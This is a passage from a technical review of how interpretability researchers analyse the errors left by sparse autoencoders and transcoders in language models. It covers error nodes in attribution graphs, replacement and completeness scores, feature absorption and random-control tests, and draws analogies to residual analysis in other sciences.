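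Koriagin and colleagues also found that SAE Boost's latents are less similar in direction to the existing latents than the other methods' latents are, and took this as a sign that they are more novel. The lower similarity could also result from training on the residual. In the pay example, regressing the residuals on family background gave a slope that was too small, because schooling had already absorbed part of the effect. A fixed SAE can likewise absorb part of a missing feature into latents that point in similar directions. A second SAE trained on the remainder would then learn only the part of the feature that differs from those latents.

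The new latents seem meaningful. Some respond to hydrogen chemistry or to thermal stability. A language model's descriptions of the chemistry latents scored 0.75 on a test of how well the descriptions predict when a latent is active, compared with 0.67 for latents of the original SAE. However, the two scores were measured on different texts, so the difference may be partly because chemistry terms are easier to describe.

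### SAEs for a single subject

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on medical text alone. They used layer 20 activations from the two Gemma models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general SAEs of similar size, and replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while many of the general SAE's latents that were active on medical text responded to common words such as "often" and "used".

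O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues. The errors of the medical SAEs were harder to predict from the activation, in both size and direction. They conclude that the SAEs had learned most of the linear features, so the remaining error was smaller but more nonlinear. If so, specialised training mainly removes the part of the error that a large enough general SAE would also remove.

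This conclusion is less certain because the paper's description of the nonlinear error conflicts with its reported figures. The paper reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, and its formula defines this as a share of the variance in the activations. By that definition, the nonlinear part grew, but the paper describes it as smaller. The figures and the description could both be true if nonlinear FVU were instead a share of the residual. For example, if the residual fell from 30% to 15% of the variance and its nonlinear part fell from 15% to 12% of the variance, the nonlinear share of the residual would rise from half to four-fifths.

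The drawback of this approach is its narrow coverage. A medical SAE is not trained to describe the model's activations well on other subjects, so anyone who wants to understand the whole model would need many such SAEs and a way to combine them. The training text was also mostly exam questions, which are more uniform than medical writing in general.

### Adding latents where errors persist

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in particular places instead of fitting the whole residual. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, they train an SAE together with a graph that links specific latents to the broader ones they depend on. For example, a latent for the appellant in a lawsuit has three "parents", which respond to appeals, to forms of the word "appeal" and to the parties in a case.

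One step of the method, residual completion, collects the SAE's errors on tokens where a latent and all its parents are active. If those errors consistently point in one direction, the SAE is probably missing something specific to that context. The method then reuses an existing latent that matches the direction, or adds a new one if none does. Selecting errors by context could expose a small, consistent pattern that would be lost in an average over all tokens.

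So far, this has not made the residual noticeably smaller. On Gemma 2 2B, the finished SAE explained 67.0% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary SAE with about the same number of active latents. In an SAE with 30,720 latents, the number of residual completions fell from 161 in the second round of training to 12 in the fifth. The method may have run out of consistent gaps to fill, or it may detect only gaps that fit its graph.

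Shen and colleagues had more success with their main aim, which was to improve the latents and the links between them. For example, removing the leading latent for a concept changed the model's output 21% more than it did in an ordinary SAE. But their main component tests isolate other steps of the method, so they do not show how much residual completion contributed.

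## Error nodes in circuit explanations of language models

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a network, while a circuit explanation is meant to trace the steps by which a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Researchers replace parts of the model with sparse substitutes that are easier to interpret, and put whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce into "error nodes". These nodes keep the explanation's arithmetic correct, but nobody knows what they represent.

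### How a circuit explanation works

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP. It receives the same input, activates a few latents from a large dictionary and adds up their directions to approximate the MLP's output.

In a per-layer transcoder, a latent contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In these, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs.

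Researchers draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to or subtracts from another.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a simple example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The open model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graph, latents for "accountant" are already active and feed other latents that promote "an". This suggests that the model chooses the article to suit a noun it has not yet written. When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning latents to zero, the model became worse at choosing "an".

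The error is the same subtraction as in an SAE, applied to a computation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it as

*e*(*x*) = MLP(*x*) − *T*(*x*),

where *T*(*x*) is the transcoder's output. The graph has one error node for every layer and token position.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They call the result a local replacement model. It has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on that prompt.

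This match is no evidence that the explanation is complete, because adding a residual back to a prediction always gives the observed value. Consider a graph with three nodes: a latent, an error node and an output. Suppose the real MLP squares its input and the prompt gives it an input of 3, so the output is 9. Here are three possible transcoders:

| Transcoder computes | Latent adds | Error node adds | Output | Output if the input becomes 4 |
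|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 0, whatever the input | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3*x* | 9 | 0 | 9 | 12 |

All three transcoders match the original on this prompt, including the one that explains nothing. When the input changes to 4, the real MLP gives 16, and all three are wrong because their error nodes keep their old values. This includes the last transcoder, which had no error on the original prompt.

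Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, and they tested this by making the same small change in the model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they matched the model's mechanism no better on this test and showed signs of doing slightly worse.

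Another of their tests was more encouraging. On 20 prompts, they switched off each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some agreement is expected because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another nearly has to match the graph. Agreement on the knock-on effects would be more informative.

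The researchers also often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions captured only part of each mechanism.

### Running the model without its error nodes

A harder test is to run the replacement model without the error nodes. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

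That transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors of this size can change many answers because they accumulate. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

Samuel Marks and colleagues had found a similar problem earlier, in circuits built from SAEs. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, severely disrupted the model. The latents that people could interpret were therefore not enough to produce the behaviour by themselves, and a circuit that works only with its error nodes in place relies partly on numbers that nobody has interpreted. The result does not show what those error nodes contain. The residual stream carries the results of all the earlier layers, so an error there could include almost anything the model has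 computed so far.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both scores use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt through latents alone. The rest comes from error nodes.

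The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node *v*, let *f* be the share of its input that comes from anything other than error nodes, and let *w* be the node's total influence on the output (1 for the output itself). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formula as

completeness = Σ*wf* / Σ*w*.

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one latent and 30% from an error node, and the latent gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The completeness score is (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8)/1.7, or about 0.74.

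Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with two graphs for the same prompt:

| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The 39% that Shi and colleagues list for error nodes is 1 minus the 0.61, so it seems to describe this one example and may not be typical. But the averages over a larger set of prompts also improved most when Ameisen and colleagues switched from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders.

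### Why shorter paths raise the score

The cross-layer graph is much better on replacement but hardly better on completeness, probably because its paths are shorter. For another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

If 80% of the influence at each step comes from nodes other than error nodes, about 60% (0.80^2.3) remains after a path of 2.3 steps. With 78% per step and 3.7 steps, 40% remains. These results are close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. At 80% per step, the longer path would still leave only 44%. So most of the difference in replacement scores could come from having fewer steps, with little improvement in how well the latents explain each step.

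Fewer steps are an advantage if the extra ones were redundant. In a per-layer graph for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing latent will break the chain.

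But the original model may take those steps. The per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model does the same. Training may encourage such shortcuts because a latent in an early layer can write to every later layer with little extra penalty, an observation that Zhuo and colleagues credit to Georg Lange and others. A higher replacement score can therefore come partly from skipping steps that the original model takes.

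### Scores for newer transcoders

Zhuo and colleagues compared several ways of training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest latents for each token, wherever in the model they occur. A simpler version keeps ten in every layer. They averaged the scores over 100 prompts:

| Training method | Active latents | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
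|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten latents per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best method, which has a high completeness score of 0.90, 38% of the influence on the output begins at error nodes.

The JumpReLU transcoder leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the score to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more routes through the graph. Score comparisons are therefore fairest between transcoders with equal numbers of active latents, since a graph with more latents is also harder to understand.

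Comparing the other two rows meets that condition. Cross-Layer TopK raises the replacement score by 0.04 while reducing the unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point. Zhuo and colleagues credit the better reconstruction for the higher score. But their method also shifts active latents away from the last layers, where it activates as few as one per token, and uses earlier latents for part of the reconstruction there. Shorter paths could also have contributed to the higher score.

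*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These figures do not show that its transcoders are better, because the scores depend on the model and the prompts. Draye, Palit and colleagues also tried training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

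The graph a person reads is less complete than these averages suggest. A full graph is too large to view, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count the removed nodes as errors too. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 when they cut the graph to 55 nodes, at their usual setting, and to 0.58 when they cut it to 27.

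An average can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

Shi and colleagues estimate that researchers found the explanation satisfying for about a quarter of prompts, which is lower than any of these scores. This judgement is subjective, but it reflects things that the scores leave out.

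### What error nodes do not measure

The most important omission is an explanation of the attention pattern. The graph includes the information that attention moves between positions, but it takes the pattern itself from the original model. Because the pattern is exactly right, it adds nothing to the error nodes, so a graph could have a perfect replacement score and still leave out the step that matters most. Hanna and Ameisen describe the effects in their graphs as exact only for given attention patterns and rescaling factors.

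In one of two examples from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this reason.

The other is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. After investigating further by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They still do not know exactly how the model uses the latents.

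The standard graph also leaves out inactive latents. This creates no error, because they contributed nothing to the output, but they can matter to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive.

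The scores also count influence through a latent as explained even if nobody understands the latent or its label is wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, one latent responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. They found this mistake by testing the latent on every pair of two-digit numbers. Such exhaustive testing is impossible for a latent that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

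### A small part can matter more than a large one

As with an SAE's errors, the size of an error node does not show how much the node matters to a particular answer. Suppose latents raise the scores of both "a" and "an" by 9, and an error node raises the score of "an" alone by 1. Latents account for 90% of the influence on "an", but the error node determines which word the model outputs.

Similarly, the planning latents that Hanna and Ameisen studied carried only a modest share of the total influence, probably because most of it came from latents that promote both "a" and "an". Yet changing the planning latents changed how often the model correctly chose "an".

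*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a more systematic test, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

The researchers asked the model about many concepts and, for each one, subtracted the model's average activation for other concepts from its activation for that concept. They split each resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

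Next they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the part of the activation representing its choice with the equivalent part for another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens part, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

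The researchers scaled both parts to the same length for this comparison. In the original vectors, the remainder is almost four times as long as the lens part. The experiment therefore shows that direction matters far more than length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

The first experiment also favours the lens part because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on the model's output and then tested that output. A second experiment partly addresses this by using concepts that the model needs for its answer but does not output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider. The lens part contained about 10–15% of the variance here. Swapping it made the answer for the new concept the model's top choice in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when the remainder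 was swapped. This gap is smaller than in the first experiment but still large.

The remainder of the activation may matter more for other tasks. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

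The lens also has technical limits. It covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and because it averages effects over many contexts, it can miss a direction that matters a great deal in every one of them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) constructs a case with two directions that affect the output equally strongly. One always pushes the output the same way, while the other pushes it one way in half of the contexts and the opposite way in the rest. The second direction's average effect is zero, so the lens finds only the first, even if the first accounts for 1% of the variance and the second for 99%.

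None of these experiments measured error nodes, and the remainder in them is not a transcoder's error. But they suggest that a transcoder could explain 90% of the variance and still miss the part that determines an answer, while one that explains much less could include that part.

### Has anyone found a mechanism in an error node?

Ameisen and colleagues describe several mechanisms they identified despite the error nodes in their graphs. Neither they nor Zhuo and colleagues report discovering a mechanism by examining an error node.

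This is not surprising, because an error node is only one vector, for one layer and one position in one prompt. It has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace what produced it, and it has no set of example texts from which to guess its meaning. By contrast, Le Verrier had decades of residuals for Uranus and could use the law of gravitation to work out how an unseen planet would produce them.

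Ameisen and colleagues found the latents for correct answers in another way. They knew the model must have worked out which year was right, but the graph contained no such step, so they looked for it themselves.

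## Which residual techniques work on neural network explanations

Most of the techniques that astronomers, economists and geneticists use on residuals also apply to neural networks. Comparisons with random controls have been especially informative. Checking whether the residual is clean is much less useful, because an SAE can rebuild activations perfectly from latents that do not match the network's features. Researchers can also repeat a network's computation exactly and alter the residual to see what changes, which they cannot do with planets or economies.

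### A perfect reconstruction with a faulty latent

A regression can attribute one variable's effect to another and still show no pattern in its residual plot. SAEs can do something similar, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls feature absorption.

Suppose a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", at right angles and each with a strength of 1. Both are present on 20% of inputs and only the first on 30%. The SAE pays a penalty equal to the sum of its latents' values. It could give each feature its own latent, or it could silence the S latent on "short" and let the "short" latent supply both directions:

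| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (S, "short") | Absorbing latents (S, "short") | Error of either SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 20% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Other words starting with S | 30% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| **Average penalty** | | **0.7** | **0.5** | |

Training therefore favours the absorbing SAE, although its S latent now has an exception that nobody would guess from its other examples. The "short" latent's direction is longer than 1 here. Many SAEs fix that length at 1. The latent then has to fire at √2, and the penalty is 0.58, which is still below 0.7.

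This comparison does not prove that training will reach the absorbing solution, but in an experiment with four artificial features, training did reach it when one feature appeared only alongside another. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that begin with S but inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent, so it contributes about as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from it.

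Across hundreds of SAEs, absorption was more common in larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35%, but note that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only first letters.

Absorption resembles omitted-variable bias in that one term is credited with another's effect and the residual doesn't reveal the error. But this SAE has a latent for each feature, so nothing is omitted. Least squares credits schooling with part of family background's effect because that improves the fit, while absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the fit. Adding family background to the regression can correct the slope on schooling, but adding latents to an SAE seems to make absorption more common.

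### Tests with known features

Leek and Storey tested their method on simulated genes, where they knew the hidden factor. The same test on a neural network requires a full list of the network's features. Nobody has that list for a language model, so researchers use artificial activations instead.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave their SAEs the same number of latents, 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. Nobody training an SAE on a real network knows the right values for these settings.

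A BatchTopK SAE picks the strongest latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately. When every feature was equally common, it explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent close to them (a cosine above 0.8). Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and JumpReLU SAEs also recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

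They then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one input in 16 for the most common to about one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This supports Olah's argument that SAEs miss rare features.

The error is still of some use as a guide. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAE types on a benchmark with correlated features, and with 20 active latents, the types that explained more variance also matched the true features better. But explained variance is hard to interpret across settings. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their average cosine similarities with the true features were 0.64 and 0.49.

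A latent has to fire at the right times as well as point in the right direction. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal with 22 features whose directions an SAE had matched very closely. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for two of these features never fired when the feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE, the same was true for up to 17.

It is uncertain how far such results carry over to real networks. TopK lost its advantage on language model activations, where it was no better than the other types at beating random controls. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its earlier success to the simplified setting.

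*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, a newer method that gives more reason for optimism. BeFOND searches repeatedly for the right latents for each input and also corrects for the slow learning of rare features. The paper cites an experiment in which a better search did not close the gap in recovery, because the learned dictionary was the bottleneck. This agrees with the finding by Engels and colleagues that a slower search hardly changed the nonlinear error. BeFOND beat standard SAEs on artificial data, and then on detecting and editing concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma result is weaker evidence that BeFOND finds the real features, because SAEs with random components also do well on tests of this kind.

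### Probes as a benchmark

Geneticists could tell that heritability was missing because they had an estimate from relatives to compare with. The nearest equivalent for a network is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a chosen property from the activations.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) compared SAEs with probes on small networks trained only on records of chess or Othello games. The records list moves, not positions, but the chess network follows the game well enough that 99.8% of its predicted moves are legal. Researchers can therefore list properties of the board that it probably represents, such as "there is a knight on f3", and check them against the actual position.

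The two scores, coverage and board reconstruction, both run from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well the best single latent for each property identifies it, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction combines all the latents that identify a property correctly at least 95% of the time.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
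| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs look much worse on coverage than on reconstruction. Their latents seem to contain most of the information about the board, but with each property spread over several latents instead of one.

A probe is a better benchmark for a single property than a family study is for a trait, because the researchers know the true state of the board and can check the probe against it. In an ordinary SAE, a latent that counts as "on" above some threshold is also a linear classifier, so no single latent should do much better than a well-trained probe. The 0.98 is therefore close to a real ceiling for coverage.

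But probes cannot measure the total of what a network represents. Family studies estimate the combined effect of all variants, including unidentified ones, while a probe covers only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of properties depends on their knowledge of the games. The gap between 0.98 and 0.48 measures what the SAE misses about the board, and no one can convert it into a share of everything the network represents.

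The benchmark can also be too high, as critics say of twin estimates. Shi and colleagues report that probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights even in a random chess network, because those rights depend partly on how many moves the players have made. A probe could therefore succeed on a trained network that keeps no record of castling. Even if the network does keep a record, the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses it.

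Probes can also show when an SAE is not the cause of a poor score. For 6 of 15 strategic chess concepts, the probes themselves scored below 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on those concepts, so the network may represent them poorly.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

An investigator who finds a pattern needs to know how often it would appear by chance. To find out, pulsar astronomers shifted the waves in their data, and Buja hid the real plot in a lineup of null plots, which show data with no real pattern. This technique suits neural networks very well because researchers can randomise any component and train the rest as usual.

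Korznikov and colleagues did this to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one control they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder, which decides when each latent fires. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12:

| | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
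|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability tests measure how well a language model's descriptions predict when latents fire. Controls scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on such tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

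The conclusion is sound, but the "near random" control is less random than its name suggests. The rule allows a direction made of 0.8 of its starting point and 0.6 of some feature at right angles to it. That direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So the control can still learn a good deal about the features, and its encoder can freely learn when each latent should fire. Fixing the directions completely lowered the score for editing facts from 0.72 to 0.55, which suggests that learned directions matter for that task.

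Explained variance was the only measure that separated trained SAEs from controls in all 30 comparisons across two models. Concept detection did so in 21 and editing in 20. The explained variance result is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because training minimises the variance left unexplained and each control is a restricted version of the same SAE. One would expect a restricted SAE to fit worse whether or not the unrestricted one had found the network's features.

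A more demanding test separates trained SAEs more clearly from an SAE with fixed random directions, which did markedly worse. Shi and colleagues describe this test, which Makelov and colleagues ran on a task where GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something. The test was whether changing a few latents could alter the model's answer in the same way as swapping in an activation from a different prompt. Limiting the number of changes probably helps to separate the SAEs, because a large random dictionary can imitate almost any edit if it can use enough latents.

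Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, these SAEs did about as well as SAEs for trained models, both at reconstructing activations and on automated interpretability scores. When the researchers instead gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the interpretability score fell to near chance. A random network still passes on regularities in the text, which an SAE can find.

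Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones with one measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, latents mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. The chess scores also separate the two clearly. Both measures depend on something that the text alone does not supply, whereas a latent may get a good description just by responding to a particular word.

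### Transplanting latents

Another technique is to propose a missing cause and test whether it accounts for the residual. A larger SAE trained on the same activations provides thousands of candidate causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) introduces SAE stitching as a way to use them. SAE stitching sorts the larger SAE's latents into those that resemble a latent in the smaller SAE and "novel" ones that do not.

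Sorting the latents matters for the same reason that an analyst has to remove schooling from family background before adding family background to a regression. If the smaller SAE already supplies 5 units of some direction, a near-copy from the larger SAE would add another 5 and create an error where there was none. Novel latents mostly avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues report that adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its mean squared error by about 10%.

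The small SAE was therefore missing something that a larger SAE could find. This test is more specific than training a second SAE on the errors, because the candidate latents come from an SAE that wasn't trained on those errors. However, the larger SAE was trained on the same activations with the same kind of objective, so it may share the smaller one's faults. The division into novel and similar latents also depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

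A lower error also doesn't show that the added latents are the network's own units. When the researchers trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents, it explained 55% of their variance using about four components for each. Chanin and colleagues mention related work in which a latent for Einstein splits into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So a transplanted latent may be a convenient combination of features. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the network uses it as a single unit, for instance by changing one component at a time.

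### Shuffling errors and comparing them across SAEs

A permutation test mainly needs many residuals, which networks easily provide, but it is hard to choose what to shuffle. Leek and Storey shuffled each gene's residuals separately, and the equivalent here is to shuffle each coordinate of the error separately across tokens. But activations vary mostly in a few directions, so the coordinates of real errors are bound to be correlated. Real errors would therefore almost always differ from shuffled ones, and that difference would not be evidence of missing features. Chance is not a serious explanation for the patterns in the errors anyway, since the regressions of Engels and colleagues predicted errors on tens of thousands of activations that they had not used for fitting.

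A more useful test would shuffle whole error vectors among tokens to see whether errors on one topic are more consistent than errors on other text. Suppose an SAE's errors on 100 chemistry tokens seem to point the same way. If 100 unrelated errors of length 1 pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about 0.1. Real errors are not random in this way, so an investigator could draw many sets of 100 errors from other text and measure the lengths of their averages. Those lengths would indicate how much consistency to expect without a missing feature, which is relevant to Shen and colleagues' residual completion because it looks for consistent errors of this kind. Drawing whole documents would be best, because neighbouring tokens are likely to have similar errors.

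Comparing residuals was even more useful than shuffling in pulsar timing, where agreement between pulsars separated gravitational waves from noise. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points, or seeds, would allow a similar test. Their errors are vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare them directly. If half of each error's variance is common to both SAEs and the other half is specific to each, the errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The specific half must come from the SAEs, since the activations are identical.

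The half common to both SAEs would be harder to interpret. It could contain features that both SAEs missed, but also errors from faults they share, such as a tendency to make reconstructions too short. Dahl and colleagues warned of the same problem in genetics, where repeating an adjustment in a second study repeats its bias. Using two different types of SAE would remove some of the shared faults.

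Comparisons of latents across seeds show that two SAEs can learn different latents and still leave similar errors, so comparing their errors as well would add information. In one pair of SAEs described by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in the first had a fairly close match in the second. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction. The others had little effect individually, but tended to lie within a small set of dimensions that did reappear.

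Comparisons across layers or models are harder. Layers of one network share a space, but a feature's direction can drift from one layer to the next. Different networks have no common space, so only the sizes of their errors on the same text are directly comparable. Comparing error sizes is a reasonable place to start, because Engels and colleagues found that a small SAE's error sizes predict a larger one's. If two unrelated networks were hard to reconstruct on the same tokens, the text would be a more likely cause than a quirk of either network.

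### Exact repetition and direct intervention

A network that processes the same text twice with the same settings produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, whereas a person asked to value the same lottery twice may give different answers. A researcher can therefore change one word or one activation, run the network again and attribute the whole difference to that change. Astronomers in the 1820s could not run this kind of experiment, because they could not remove Neptune and observe the other planets again.

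Repeating a measurement removes measurement noise but not other sources of random variation. The result for one prompt may not hold for another, and an SAE trained with a different seed may have different latents. Researchers still need a good sample of prompts and, ideally, several SAEs trained with different seeds.

The second advantage is that researchers can change the residual itself. They can delete it, restore part of it or replace it with the residual from another prompt, and then measure how the output changes. This is how they learned that both parts of an SAE's error affect a model's predictions, and that some circuits stop working without their error nodes. Mill wanted investigators to produce a suspected cause separately and observe its effect, which is rarely possible with a planet or a national economy.

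An intervention can show that a residual matters without showing what it contains. It can also mislead if it creates an activation unlike any the network normally produces. A good intervention therefore tests a specific prediction about the effect of a realistic change.

For example, on the word "short", the SAE with separate latents and the absorbing SAE both have zero error, so studying their residuals can't distinguish them. But if a latent stands for "starts with S", switching it off should remove that direction from the activation and make the model worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off does remove the direction in the SAE with separate latents, but changes nothing in the absorbing SAE because the latent was already off.
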